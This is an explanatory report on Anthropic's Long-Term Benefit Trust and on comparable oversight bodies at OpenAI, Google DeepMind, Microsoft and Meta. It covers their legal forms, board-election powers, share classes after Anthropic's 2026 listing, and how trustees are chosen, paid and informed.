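# Long-Term Benefit Trusts and other oversight bodies in AI companies: what they can approve, when they are only consulted, and who can abolish them

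## Why some AI companies have oversight bodies, and the law they are built from

An oversight body in an AI company is a trust, foundation, committee or council, inside or attached to the company, that has a formal role in safety decisions. The best known is the Long-Term Benefit Trust of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Its trustees, up to five people with no financial stake in the company, elect and remove some of the company's directors. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta have set up bodies with quite different powers. Most companies in other industries have nothing comparable. Some AI developers do because of a gap in ordinary company law: directors answer to shareholders, but a dangerous AI model may also harm people who own no shares.

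Economists call a cost that falls on someone outside a transaction an externality, and pollution is the usual example. Anthropic based its public case for the Trust on this idea. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain for terms that reflect what a deal costs them. The general public has no contract with an AI developer and so cannot charge it for a risk. Anthropic said the externalities of AI could range from national security risks and economic disruption to "fundamental threats to humanity", but could also include large benefits to health and safety. It added that the laws and norms restraining other hazardous industries had not yet caught up with AI.

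Limited liability widens the gap because stockholders can lose only what they paid for their shares. If the damage exceeds the company's assets and insurance, the victims bear the rest. Anthropic warned in its stock-market listing filing, which it made public in October 2026, that damages from a catastrophic AI incident could be too large to insure, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

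The usual remedy for an externality is regulation. An oversight body that a company designs for itself is a substitute, and a weaker one if the company can also redesign it. Anthropic's claims for the Trust were fairly modest. It expected public benefit and commercial success to agree in most daily decisions and did not expect the trustees to intervene in those. The Trust was for extreme cases, such as making sure that the company's leaders have reason to test a future model for catastrophic risks even when they could be first to market by skipping the tests. In Head Topics' *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School gives the example of a company that has a very advanced model ready and must decide whether to hold it back for a couple of months of extra tests. The delay would cost stockholders money, but most of the people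 the tests might protect are not stockholders.

### Boards, charters and classes of share

A corporation's board of directors is a small group (seven seats at Anthropic) that chooses the chief executive, supervises management and makes the largest decisions. Stockholders elect the directors and can remove them. Directors owe fiduciary duties, which are legal obligations to act for someone else's benefit. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves properly before they decide. The duty of loyalty forbids them from putting their own interests ahead of those of the company and its stockholders. Stockholders can sue directors who breach either duty. Companies also often pay directors partly in shares, which gives directors a personal interest in the share price.

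Lawyers disagree about how far the directors of an ordinary corporation may favour customers or the public at the stockholders' expense. Anthropic took no side in that debate and relied on the narrower observation that only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors, so every important form of accountability pushes a board towards the stockholders' financial interests. The sale of Twitter to Elon Musk in 2022 illustrates this pressure. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, who argues that even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk the wrong person to police public debate, refusing his offer would have breached their duties because it was so far above their advisers' valuation.

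A company's certificate of incorporation, or charter, is the founding document it files with the state, and it sets the rules on who votes for what. It can divide the company's stock into classes with different rights to vote and to receive money, so the people who control a company may not be the ones who own most of it.

Anthropic is an extreme case. It priced 980 million Class A shares at $83 each on 18 November 2026 and listed on the Nasdaq exchange the next day, as Anthropic (2026) announced. Buyers paid about $81.3 billion and got one vote per share. The seven co-founders hold a single Class F share through Founder LLC, which carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters. All the Class A shares together carry the other 49.9%, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Strategic partners hold most of the Class N shares, which have almost no votes. Employees other than the co-founders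 have Class E shares, which carry votes on a few matters and have no economic value. The Trust holds the one Class T share, which also has no economic value but elects a majority of the board. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) pointed out on the first day of trading that public investors can outvote neither the founders nor the Trust.

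How easily an oversight body's powers can be changed or removed depends largely on which document contains them. Managers can usually rewrite an internal policy on their own, and a board can dissolve a committee it created. Changing a Delaware charter generally takes a board resolution and a stockholder vote, and changing a contract takes whatever consents the contract requires.

### What a public benefit corporation changes

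A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom its conduct materially affects, and a public purpose stated in its charter. Anthropic was one before its listing and still is. Its charter purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. OpenAI's business is also a public benefit corporation.

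Accounts differ on how strong the duty is. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that Delaware law "expressly permits" directors to balance these interests, and described the result as legal latitude. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the October 2026 filing, described an obligation. The Delaware statute's wording favours the stronger reading, since it provides that the board "shall" manage the company in a way that balances the three interests. But the statute assigns them no weights, so a board may comply whether it gives safety a lot of weight or rather little. The experts Ortutay interviewed thought that Anthropic had wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society.

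The form clearly protects directors who want to be cautious. If Anthropic's board delays a profitable model, a stockholder who sues over the lost profit has a harder case than they would against an ordinary company. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that Anthropic warned investors in the filing that it might delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its purpose, reducing near-term stockholder value. The form does more than a slogan such as "Don't Be Evil," which Google put in its 2004 prospectus and which, as Ortutay notes, did not bind anyone.

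Yet the form gives the public no new power over a board that prefers profit. People harmed by a model still cannot elect or remove directors, or sue them for striking the wrong balance. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that the form alone does not make directors accountable to anyone besides stockholders or change their incentives. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told Ortutay that the real test would come when public benefit became costly. Permission to be careful may not matter much then if only the stockholders, who bear the cost, can replace the directors. To address this problem, Anthropic created what it called "a different kind of stockholder", which votes for directors but has no money at stake.

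### A trust without beneficiaries

In an ordinary trust, someone hands property to trustees, who must manage it for the benefit of somebody else. If parents leave money in trust for a child, the child is the beneficiary and can go to court if the trustees squander it.

A purpose trust has no named beneficiaries. Its trustees manage the property to achieve a stated purpose, so someone other than a beneficiary has to complain if they fail to. For charities, this is traditionally a public official, normally the attorney general. Delaware also allows purpose trusts under a separate provision of its trust law. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, cites that provision as the basis of Anthropic's arrangement. The three lawyers helped to design and draft the Trust as outside counsel, so they are better placed to explain how it works than to judge how well it works.

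In their account, the Trust's property is the Class T stock, and the Trust's purpose mirrors Anthropic's own. The trustees must use their votes to ensure that the company combines profit with its mission and the interests of those it affects. A Delaware trust institution serves as an additional, administrative trustee, with narrow powers that keep the Trust under Delaware law and within reach of Delaware's courts. Instead of beneficiaries, the trust agreement (the contract that sets the trustees' powers and duties) names the company itself and certain groups of large, long-standing stockholders, but not the public, as the parties who may enforce it.

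### Four kinds of power

Descriptions of oversight bodies often don't distinguish the right to be heard from the right to refuse. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) defines control as requiring identifiable people who can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop it while stopping it still helps. Under this definition, someone who can only warn or recommend does not have control. Sorting a body's rights into four kinds makes it easier to see how much control it has.

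Appointment power is the right to elect and remove directors. This is the main power of Anthropic's Trust. The trustees choose directors but do not run the company themselves. They cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, as NDTV Profit notes, but they can replace directors, and the board can dismiss him. This influence works slowly and depends on directors acting as the trustees hoped.

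An approval right is in practice a veto, because a decision cannot take effect until the holder agrees. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post about the company before its listing, Anthropic's charter as amended in September 2026 gave the Trust an approval right over any conversion of the Class T stock into ordinary shares. That veto protected the Trust's own position and did not affect whether the company could release a model.

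A consultation right entitles its holder to give a view before others make a decision, but they don't have to follow it. For example, a town council that must invite comments on a new road can still build it if people object. Anthropic's Trust must be consulted when the board amends the company's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how Anthropic tests and safeguards its most capable models. The trustees, in turn, must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive before they appoint a new trustee, according to Morley and colleagues. Vox reported in July 2023 that the company's executives could not veto the choice.

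A notice right is weaker still. Its holder learns of a decision or receives a report, but nobody has to ask for the holder's opinion. Under Anthropic's charter before the listing, the Trust was entitled to advance notice of certain actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the shares. loops presumes that this was meant to give the Trust time to act through the directors it elects. If so, the notice was valuable mainly because the Trust could act on it through those directors.

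### How Anthropic's Trust came about

Anthropic's founders planned something like the Trust from the start. The documents for its 2021 Series A, the company's first large funding round, provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would elect its first director in 2023. In the meantime, Anthropic reworked the legal structure and had lawyers look for ways to defeat it. Morley, Berger and Simmerman took part, as did Noah Feldman of Harvard Law School, who had earlier proposed that Facebook create the court-like body that became Meta's Oversight Board.

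The committee became a trust in 2023. When Anthropic closed its Series C round, which raised $450 million, it amended its charter to create the Class T stock. The amendment also gave the Series C and later investors their own director, at the same time as Anthropic promised eventual control of the board to people with no money invested in the company. Anthropic announced the Trust that September.

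The trustees would at first choose one of Anthropic's five directors, then two and then three, as time passed or the company raised more money. Anthropic promised them a majority within four years, however much it raised. It said it was delaying the majority because a young company works best with few people to satisfy, and because an untried structure might need correcting. Anthropic called the arrangement an experiment and said it was not ready to offer the Trust as an example for others.

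By early October 2026, shortly before the filing, the board had grown to seven seats. The Trust could fill four of them, although loops counted one of the four as vacant. After the listing, the Trust still elects four of the seven directors, but according to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, one of the four needs the consent of a board committee that the founders are likely to control.

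### The main bodies compared

Anthropic's rivals started from different legal structures. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later added a business, so its foundation controls the company. Google DeepMind relies on councils of its own staff. Microsoft and OpenAI formed a joint board to review models that both would deploy. Meta's Oversight Board rules on posts on Meta's social networks and has no authority over the release of AI models, but it is included here because its decisions on individual cases bind the company.

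A company's legal form does not fully show who holds power over it. Anthropic and OpenAI's business are both public benefit corporations, but that status does not give anyone the power to choose directors, which OpenAI's foundation has. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) rated Anthropic's status "a bigger deal" than OpenAI's foundation, but the foundation seems the more important of the two.

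The last column of the table gives the latest date for which there is good evidence that each body existed. That date falls after the listing only for Anthropic's Trust. An internal council can lapse without an announcement, so the older dates don't prove that a body is still active.

| Body | Year | Legal form | Strongest power | Last confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | 2023 | Purpose trust under Delaware law | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | November 2026 |
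| OpenAI Foundation | 2015; present name since 2025 | Nonprofit corporation | Appoints and removes the directors of OpenAI's business | June 2026 |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | 2024 | Committee of the Foundation's board | Can hold back the release of a model | October 2025 |
| Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council and AGI Safety Council | By 2024 | Internal councils with no separate legal existence | Review research and models against the company's safety rules | April 2025 |
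| Microsoft and OpenAI Deployment Safety Board | By 2022 | Joint board under the two companies' partnership | Approves the most capable models before deployment | 2024; present status unclear |
| Meta's Oversight Board | 2020 | Limited liability company with funding from a separate trust | Binding rulings on whether individual posts stay up | 2025 |

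## Electing and removing directors

The Trust's main power comes from its single Class T share. Anthropic's charter lets the holder of that share elect directors to some board seats, and other stockholders have no vote on those seats.

The trustees vote the share as a unit, as Ortutay explained, so they have to agree on a candidate. They cannot sell the share, and it carries no vote on matters that go to stockholders generally, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which companies file with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. Anthropic merged 1,000 Class T shares into one in September 2026, loops reports. The Trust had owned all 1,000, so its power stayed the same.

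Morley and colleagues describe this class of shares as the Trust's foundation. A right written into the charter is stronger than a promise by managers to accept the trustees' candidates, but the charter may not contain all the rules. It refers to a "Voting Agreement" that the Trust appears to have joined. Anthropic had not published that agreement by 7 October 2026, when loops pointed out that it might require the trustees to appoint directors in certain ways. Investors in private companies often sign such agreements, promising to vote for each other's candidates, and the agreements usually end when the company lists its shares.

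### From one seat to a majority

Anthropic's 2023 announcement, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, said the Trust would gain the right to elect a majority of the board within four years, but did not specify the time and funding milestones along the way. The charter specified them, and AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* gave the dates after its author obtained the charter from the State of Delaware. The board had five seats at the time. The Trust was meant to fill one in September 2023, and it gained the right to fill a second in July 2024 and a third in November 2024.

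The Trust's right to elect a majority of the board was the last step in the charter. It would take effect on 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. Anthropic raised the money quickly enough that the Trust gained this right two and a half years before the 2027 date.

The trustees filled their board seats more slowly than they gained the right to. They elected their first director, the software entrepreneur Jay Kreps, in May 2024, and chose Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings a year later. In Advanced Television's *Netflix's Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (2025), the Trust's chair, Neil Buddy Shah, cited Hastings's leadership experience, philanthropy and commitment to addressing the social challenges of AI. Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors who also served in the first Trump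 administration, joined on 13 February 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Names Former Microsoft, GM Executive Liddell to Board* (2026). Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, followed on 14 April.

| Trust's seat | Right began | Director | Joined | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | September 2023 | Jay Kreps | May 2024 | 8 months |
| Second | July 2024 | Reed Hastings | May 2025 | 10 months |
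| Third | November 2024 | Chris Liddell (probably the Trust's choice) | February 2026 | 15 months |
| Fourth | When the board grew to seven seats; date unclear | Vas Narasimhan | April 2026 | Unclear |

When Anthropic announced Narasimhan's appointment, it said that Trust-appointed directors now formed a majority of the board. This was more than a year ahead of its public promise to reach a majority by 2027, but 17 months after the charter first allowed the Trust to elect one.

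The charter set dates from which the Trust could elect directors but no deadline for doing so, and a careful search for a director takes months. That seems enough to excuse the eight months before Kreps joined the board. It is a weaker excuse for the delay in filling the third seat, because the company's models were improving quickly while the trustees searched. For part of 2024 the board had only four members, one of them elected by the Trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* lists the four as Dario and Daniela Amodei, the investor Yasmin Razavi, and Kreps.

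It is also hard to tell who chose Liddell. Anthropic named the Trust in the first sentence of its announcement about Narasimhan, but when Liddell joined, it wrote only that stockholders and the Trust elect the board. loops infers that the Trust chose him because other stockholders had filled all the other seats. Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, at first concluded the same, but later thought it more likely that Anthropic was counting Daniela Amodei as a Trust appointee.

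The older charter helps explain this, because it gave one seat to the holders of common stock, one to investors and eventually three to the Trust. Both Amodeis sat on the board throughout, so one of them seems to have held a seat that the trustees could have given to somebody else. By October 2026 the common stockholders had two seats, one for each Amodei, so the more recent evidence suggests that Liddell holds a Trust seat. Either way, the Trust's count in April comes to four of seven. Still, a Trust seat exists to make a director accountable to the trustees, and outsiders should not have to work out by elimination who holds one.

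None of the four directors made a career in AI safety. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi concludes that the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance and not for AI safety. In making the case for Narasimhan, Daniela Amodei said he had overseen the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines in one of the most regulated industries. That experience is relevant to the Trust's purpose because drug companies routinely hold back valuable products until they have finished testing them. KSL reported that he and Liddell made up the board's safety and risk committee when Anthropic filed. They would still have to rely on others to judge whether a safety test on an AI model was any good.

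### The board before the listing

The Trust's majority lasted 38 days. Kreps stepped down on 22 May 2026, presumably because of a conflict of interest, and by 7 October the trustees had not replaced him. The board then looked like this, on loops' reading of the September charter:

| Who elected the seat | Seats | Directors |
|---|---|---|
| Common stockholders | 2 | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei |
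| Investors with voting preferred stock | 1 | Yasmin Razavi |
| The Trust | 4 | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan, one vacancy |

A board of six directors can tie three to three. The charter gave the chief executive an extra vote to break a tie if he was also a director and had no conflict of interest in the matter. If the Trust's three directors had voted against the other three that summer, Dario Amodei could have used his extra vote to defeat the Trust's directors four to three.

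He could not have used the extra vote on a motion to dismiss him, because his conflict of interest would have been obvious. But he would not have needed it, because a tied motion fails. The vacancy therefore turned the Trust's majority into a minority on any question that divided the two groups. The trustees could have ended this at any time by electing someone, and loops urged them to do so promptly.

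An earlier version of the charter had a further check on the Trust's directors. On matters listed in a private agreement with investors, the board needed the consent of either the investors' director or 61% of all directors. A full set of three Trust appointees on the old five-seat board would have made up only 60%. Anthropic had dropped the clause from the charter by September 2026, although loops thought the private agreement probably still gave the investors' director some powers.

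### Five classes of share

Anthropic's filing of 26 October 2026 described a different structure that would take effect around the listing. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, counted five classes of common stock, only one of which was for sale.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the founders and other stockholders | One per share | Yes |
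| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |
| T | The Trust | Elects and removes the Class T directors | None |
| F | Founder LLC | 50.1% of the total on general matters | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few matters only | None |

Class N shares let a strategic partner own a large stake in Anthropic without voting. They generally convert to voting Class A shares when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. Google and Amazon both hold Class N stock, according to thezvi.

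The Class F share gives Founder LLC 50.1% of the general vote, and that percentage stays fixed even if Anthropic issues new Class A shares. At many other technology companies, founders own shares with ten votes each, and their control shrinks as they sell or as the company issues more stock. Financial Express reported that each founder who remains at Anthropic gets one vote on how Founder LLC uses its 50.1%. If a simple majority decides, four people can direct more than half of the general vote.

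The founders' actual share of the vote is larger because they also own Class A stock. Financial Express lists roughly 240 million to 245 million shares, including some options, for each of the seven at the end of September, or about 1.7 billion in total. The Tech Portal's valuation of $1.1 trillion at $83 a share implies about 13 billion shares outstanding. If the founders vote their own stock the same way as the Class F share, they probably control more than 55% of the total vote.

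The Class F share carries votes in the election of every director outside the Trust's class. Before the listing, investors with preferred stock could elect a director. Now the founders have enough votes to fill every seat outside the Trust's class by themselves, and a pension fund or index fund that dislikes their candidate can do little more than object.

Once most of the founders have gone and the Class F share has lapsed, the board will divide into three groups of similar size that serve three-year terms, KSL reported. Companies once commonly used this arrangement, known as a staggered board, to obstruct hostile takeovers, because a buyer has to win more than one annual election to replace most of the directors. thezvi expects the founders to largely run Anthropic until the board divides, and the Trust to run it after that.

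Anthropic amended the filing on 2 and 10 November. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) covered the second amendment and described the same two centres of power. At that point, Anthropic planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. The final offering was about 155 million shares larger and priced above that range. Business partners bought a further $26 billion of stock in a private placement. About 956 million of the shares in the public offering were new, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, and existing holders sold the rest.

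The listing went ahead on 19 November, and weak voting rights evidently did not put buyers off. The next day, The Korea Times' *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO as it breaks records* (2026) again described the Trust as able to elect or remove a majority of the board.

### The seventh director

In November Ortutay reported that the Trust directly elects three of the seven directors and that other stockholders, with the founders in the majority, elect three more. The Trust nominates the seventh, who can be seated or removed only with the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control. The filing's cover, however, describes the Class T directors as a majority of the authorized board, which on a board of seven means at least four.

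The two accounts are consistent if the seventh director holds a Class T seat with an extra restriction, and the evidence suggests this is the case. thezvi, who read the filing closely, wrote that the Class T directors will be a majority but that one of their seats is "trickier". On the day of the listing, The Tech Portal counted four seats for the Class T share. Anthropic's own wording also allows for an exception, saying that the Trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove" these directors. So only the Trust can nominate directors for the four seats, but it fully controls just three of them.

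Nasdaq treats a company as "controlled" when one person, group or company holds more than half of the voting power for electing its directors, and it exempts controlled companies from some of its rules, including the requirement for an independent nominating committee. Anthropic qualifies because of the Trust's power over the board, according to KSL, and is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, a founder, on the nominating committee, which can refuse the Trust's fourth director.

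The trustees cannot elect the seventh director without the committee's consent, though they can propose another candidate if the committee turns one down. They cannot remove the seventh director on their own either. This probably makes that director the most secure member of the board and the one with the least reason to please anybody. Such a director may well judge a dispute between safety and revenue more fairly than the other six, but the trustees cannot count on this seat as they can on their other three.

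### Counting votes on a board of seven

A board normally decides by a majority of the directors who vote. If the Trust's three freely chosen directors wanted to delay a new model and the three directors elected by other stockholders wanted to release it, the result would depend on the seventh director's vote.

| Seventh seat | For delay | Against delay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filled; sides with the Trust's three | 4 | 3 | The board delays the model |
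| Filled; sides with the other three | 3 | 4 | The motion fails |
| Vacant | 3 | 3 | The motion fails |

An empty seat therefore has the same effect in this case as a hostile director. If the chief executive's extra vote still applied after the listing, he could also use it to pass his own side's motions when the board was tied. Without it, neither side could pass anything the other opposed, which would favor whoever was content with the existing plan. That is usually management, which can carry on with its work without asking the board. But on a decision that requires a board vote, such as a merger, the Trust's three directors could block the founders just as effectively.

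The founders therefore do not need a friendly seventh director to stop the Trust's side from winning a vote. If their allies on the nominating committee keep refusing candidates, the seat stays open and the board stays tied. This would be conspicuous at a listed company, and nothing suggests it has happened.

Real directors don't vote in two neat blocs. Hastings might think a delay is pointless, or Razavi might want one. The trustees' power lies in replacing directors afterwards. They can remove and replace any of their three directors who repeatedly votes in a way they think betrays the company's purpose, but they have to ask the nominating committee before doing the same with the seventh director. Stavros Gadinis, the Berkeley law professor whom Ortutay interviewed, similarly said that trustees who disagree with the board would have to go to the effort of removing directors, and "they may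 not be able to remove a majority."

### What elected directors are free to refuse

Even the power to elect a majority of the board would not let the trustees run Anthropic. Directors have the same legal duties whoever elected them, which require them to weigh each decision on its merits. A director may listen to the trustees and then vote the other way, but would risk breaching the duty of care by simply carrying out their instructions.

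In its 2023 announcement, Anthropic wrote that it expected the board to make the important decisions on the way to much more powerful AI. The Trust would offer advice and change the directors' incentives, since a majority of them would answer to the trustees as well as to stockholders. That incentive is stronger the more a director minds losing the seat. Hastings and Narasimhan had long and successful careers before they joined Anthropic's board, so they may not worry much about removal or about pressure from the founders.

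The trustees would need several steps to replace Anthropic's chief executive, because they have no power to dismiss him. On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei pledged that Anthropic would pace the training and deployment of its systems, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe", according to Hindustan Times. If the trustees came to believe he had broken that pledge and wanted to replace him, they would first have to persuade the directors they had elected. If those directors disagreed, the trustees could replace three of them, but they would have to find three suitable people willing to join during a public quarrel. The new directors would then have to study the matter and reach their own view. Even if all three favoured dismissal, they would be one vote short of a majority, and the seventh director would decide.

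That process could take weeks or longer, while a company can release a model in an afternoon. Appointment power is therefore much better suited to problems that develop slowly, such as a board that has gradually stopped asking hard questions, than to a single urgent decision. It also works partly through the prospect of its use, because a chief executive who knows that the trustees can change three directors, and perhaps a fourth, has a reason to keep the trustees satisfied long before anyone calls a vote.

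### The OpenAI Foundation's power over its directors

The OpenAI Foundation has a broader version of the same right. Under the structure OpenAI adopted in October 2025, the Foundation appoints and can remove all the directors of OpenAI Group, the public benefit corporation that runs the business. If the Foundation wanted a new chief executive and the company's board refused, the Foundation could replace the entire board. In the same situation, Anthropic's trustees could be sure of replacing only three of seven directors.

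The OpenAI Foundation would find it harder to act against OpenAI Group's board than its formal powers suggest, because the two boards consist largely of the same people. When OpenAI reorganised, nearly all the Foundation's directors also sat on OpenAI Group's board, including Sam Altman, the chief executive. Directors who have approved a decision at the company are unlikely to remove themselves for it when acting for the Foundation. Anthropic's trustees do not sit on the board they elect, so they can assess its decisions without having taken part in them.

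The two bodies also have different financial interests. The Foundation received about a quarter of OpenAI Group's shares in the reorganisation and uses them to fund its charitable work, so a delay that lowers the company's value also reduces the Foundation's resources. The Class T share has no monetary value, whatever happens to Anthropic's share price. Anthropic's trustees therefore have fewer reasons to hesitate before using their legal right, although the Foundation's is stronger. Resistance from employees and investors can defeat even a strong right, as it did in November 2023, when OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman and took him back within days.

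## How trustees are chosen, informed and kept independent

The trustees' power over Anthropic's board is only useful if they are willing to disagree with the company and know when they should. That depends on who chooses them, who pays them and what they can find out.

Anthropic announced in September 2023 that its board had chosen the first five trustees after a year of searching and interviewing. Every later trustee has needed the votes of the trustees already serving. Morley and colleagues compare this to how a hospital's directors appoint new directors. The trustees must consult the company before electing someone, but they can elect a person it dislikes.

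The trustees choose their own successors, which stops investors and executives from filling the Trust with allies. It also gives everyone else no say in the choice, including the public the Trust exists to protect. Anthropic's board selected the first five trustees, and that selection may have a lasting influence because a group that picks its own members will probably keep picking people it finds congenial. Since January 2026, the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, has been the only one of those five still serving.

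It is hard to tell how much the company's opinion counts in later elections. When Anthropic announced that Richard Fontaine had joined the Trust, Fontaine mentioned his conversations with Dario and Daniela Amodei as well as with the Trust. Such meetings let a candidate check that the company is serious. They also let the executives object early, when the trustees can still drop the candidate, and outsiders would not know if this had happened.

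Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms so that their peers reassess them often. This makes it easy to replace a trustee who has stopped paying attention, but also one who keeps raising awkward objections. Governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, can serve for 14 years, which protects them from politicians who dislike their decisions. Short terms would do more harm if Anthropic's chief executive decided on renewals, but the group is so small that two or three trustees can end a colleague's service.

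### Nine trustees in three years

Nine people have served on the Trust, and five have left. The latest list of members is in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026), published on 21 October 2026, five days before Anthropic's public filing.

| Trustee | Main position on joining | Joined | Left | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Chief executive, Clinton Health Access Initiative | 2023 | Still serving | |
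| Jason Matheny | Chief executive, RAND Corporation | 2023 | December 2023 | To avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work |
| Paul Christiano | Founder, Alignment Research Center | 2023 | April 2024 | To join the US AI Safety Institute |
| Kanika Bahl | Chief executive, Evidence Action | 2023 | January 2026 | End of term |
| Zach Robinson | Interim chief executive, Effective Ventures US | 2023 | January 2026 | End of term |
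| Richard Fontaine | Chief executive, Center for a New American Security | June 2025 | Still serving | |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | President, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | January 2026 | August 2026 | To become an Anthropic executive |
| Ben Bernanke | Economist at the Brookings Institution; former Federal Reserve chair | July 2026 | Still serving | |
| Christopher Stubbs | Astrophysicist, Harvard University | October 2026 | Still serving | |

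The Trust has not had five members since Matheny left. For about 14 months from April 2024 it had three. During that time it gained the right to elect its second and third directors, so the shortage of trustees may help explain why those board seats stayed empty for so long.

Anthropic (2026) announced on 21 January that Bahl and Robinson had finished their terms, and gave no further reason. Shah credited them with helping to appoint Jay Kreps and Reed Hastings to the board. Their departure left Shah as the only trustee with more than about seven months' experience. New trustees need time to learn how the company works and which of its assurances to question, and the Trust keeps losing people who have learned this.

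### Pay without shares

Trustees cannot buy or hold Anthropic shares, and their pay cannot depend on the company's profits or actions, according to Financial Express' summary of the October 2026 filing. Each trustee receives $400,000 a year in cash, and Shah gets another $25,000 as chair.

Anthropic's outside directors receive a similar total, but most of it will be in stock. Under a policy the company adopted in September 2026, they get $100,000 a year in cash and, from 2027, $325,000 in stock. Most of a director's pay will therefore be worth more if the share price rises. A trustee's pay doesn't depend on Anthropic's value, so a trustee loses no pay by supporting a costly delay to a model.

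The fee is generous for a role that trustees combine with other jobs, and it comes from the company they oversee. But to keep it, a trustee needs the support of the other trustees, not the executives, which limits the company's influence over any one trustee. The company would have more influence if it could cut the fee for all of them, but Financial Express does not report who sets the amount.

Shah will also have an indirect interest in the share price as one of the first managers of the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, a charitable fund separate from the Trust. According to Kahn, Anthropic said in October that it would put 5% of its shares into the fund to support philanthropic organisations and possibly people harmed by AI, such as workers who lose their jobs to it. That stake would be worth about $55 billion at the offering price.

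None of that money would belong to Shah, but he would help run one of the world's largest charitable funds, and holding back a profitable model could shrink that fund. The OpenAI Foundation's directors have the same difficulty, since the foundation holds a larger stake in OpenAI's business. The fund would at least not add to anyone's voting power, because its Class N shares carry no votes, as thezvi explains.

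### From trustee to executive

Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left the Trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's first Chief Global Affairs Officer. He had been a trustee for about seven months. His new job includes managing relations with governments, and he reports to Daniela Amodei, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuellar as first global affairs chief*.

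Trustees who are barred from owning shares still have a financial interest in the company if they can hope for a job there. Executives can earn far more than trustees. Anthropic's finance chief, for example, had a salary of $1.25 million in 2026, plus stock options and share awards. Anthropic did not announce what it would pay Cuéllar.

During Cuéllar's seven months as a trustee, the Trust elected Vas Narasimhan and probably Chris Liddell to the board. He was one of only three trustees when the Trust chose Bernanke in July. By the end of August he had agreed to work for executives whom the Trust's directors supervise.

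There is no sign that the prospect of a job at Anthropic affected any of these choices, and Cuéllar may not have considered one until the summer. But Anthropic did not disclose when the talks began or whether he stepped back from Trust business during them. It also did not mention a waiting period for trustees who join the company, and said only that the Trust would select a successor under its "normal process". The unpublished trust agreement may contain a rule on such moves, but Anthropic did not mention one.

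US law is stricter about auditors. An accounting firm generally cannot audit a listed company if the company's chief executive or chief financial officer worked on its audit while at that firm within the previous year. A similar waiting period before trustees could join Anthropic would occasionally prevent the company from hiring a good candidate, but it would make it easier to trust that trustees weren't acting with a future job there in mind.

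In Cuéllar's defence, he left the Trust rather than try to hold both roles. He may also bring some of the Trust's concerns to the company's leadership, but that benefits Anthropic more than the Trust, which again had only three members. Matheny set a higher standard in 2023 by leaving over potential conflicts rather than an actual one.

### What trustees can find out

Trustees also need information and people who can help them interpret it. An agreement with Anthropic lets the trustees request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose. Morley and colleagues write that the company can refuse for certain reasons, such as protecting customers' confidential information or avoiding clearly unreasonable expense or effort that far outweighs the benefit to the Trust.

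If the trustees heard that Anthropic had cut a safety test short, they could ask for the results, and Anthropic could withhold any part that revealed a customer's data. The grounds for refusal that the lawyers describe would not let Anthropic withhold results merely because they were embarrassing, but the lawyers give examples, not a full list. They also do not explain who decides if Anthropic and the trustees disagree about whether a request is reasonable.

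A right to request information also helps trustees only if they know what to ask for. Anthropic sends the Trust some safety reports without a request, but those reports may leave out problems that managers have missed or played down. Employees might tell trustees about such problems if they could speak to them in private. Neither Anthropic nor its lawyers described a way for them to do so when they introduced the Trust in 2023.

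Anthropic paid the Trust $8.4 million in the first nine months of 2026, Financial Express reports. No more than four trustees served at once in that period, so their fees would have totaled at most about $1.2 million if the current rate applied throughout. That would leave at least $7 million for other purposes, which could pay for several full-time specialists and a good deal of legal advice.

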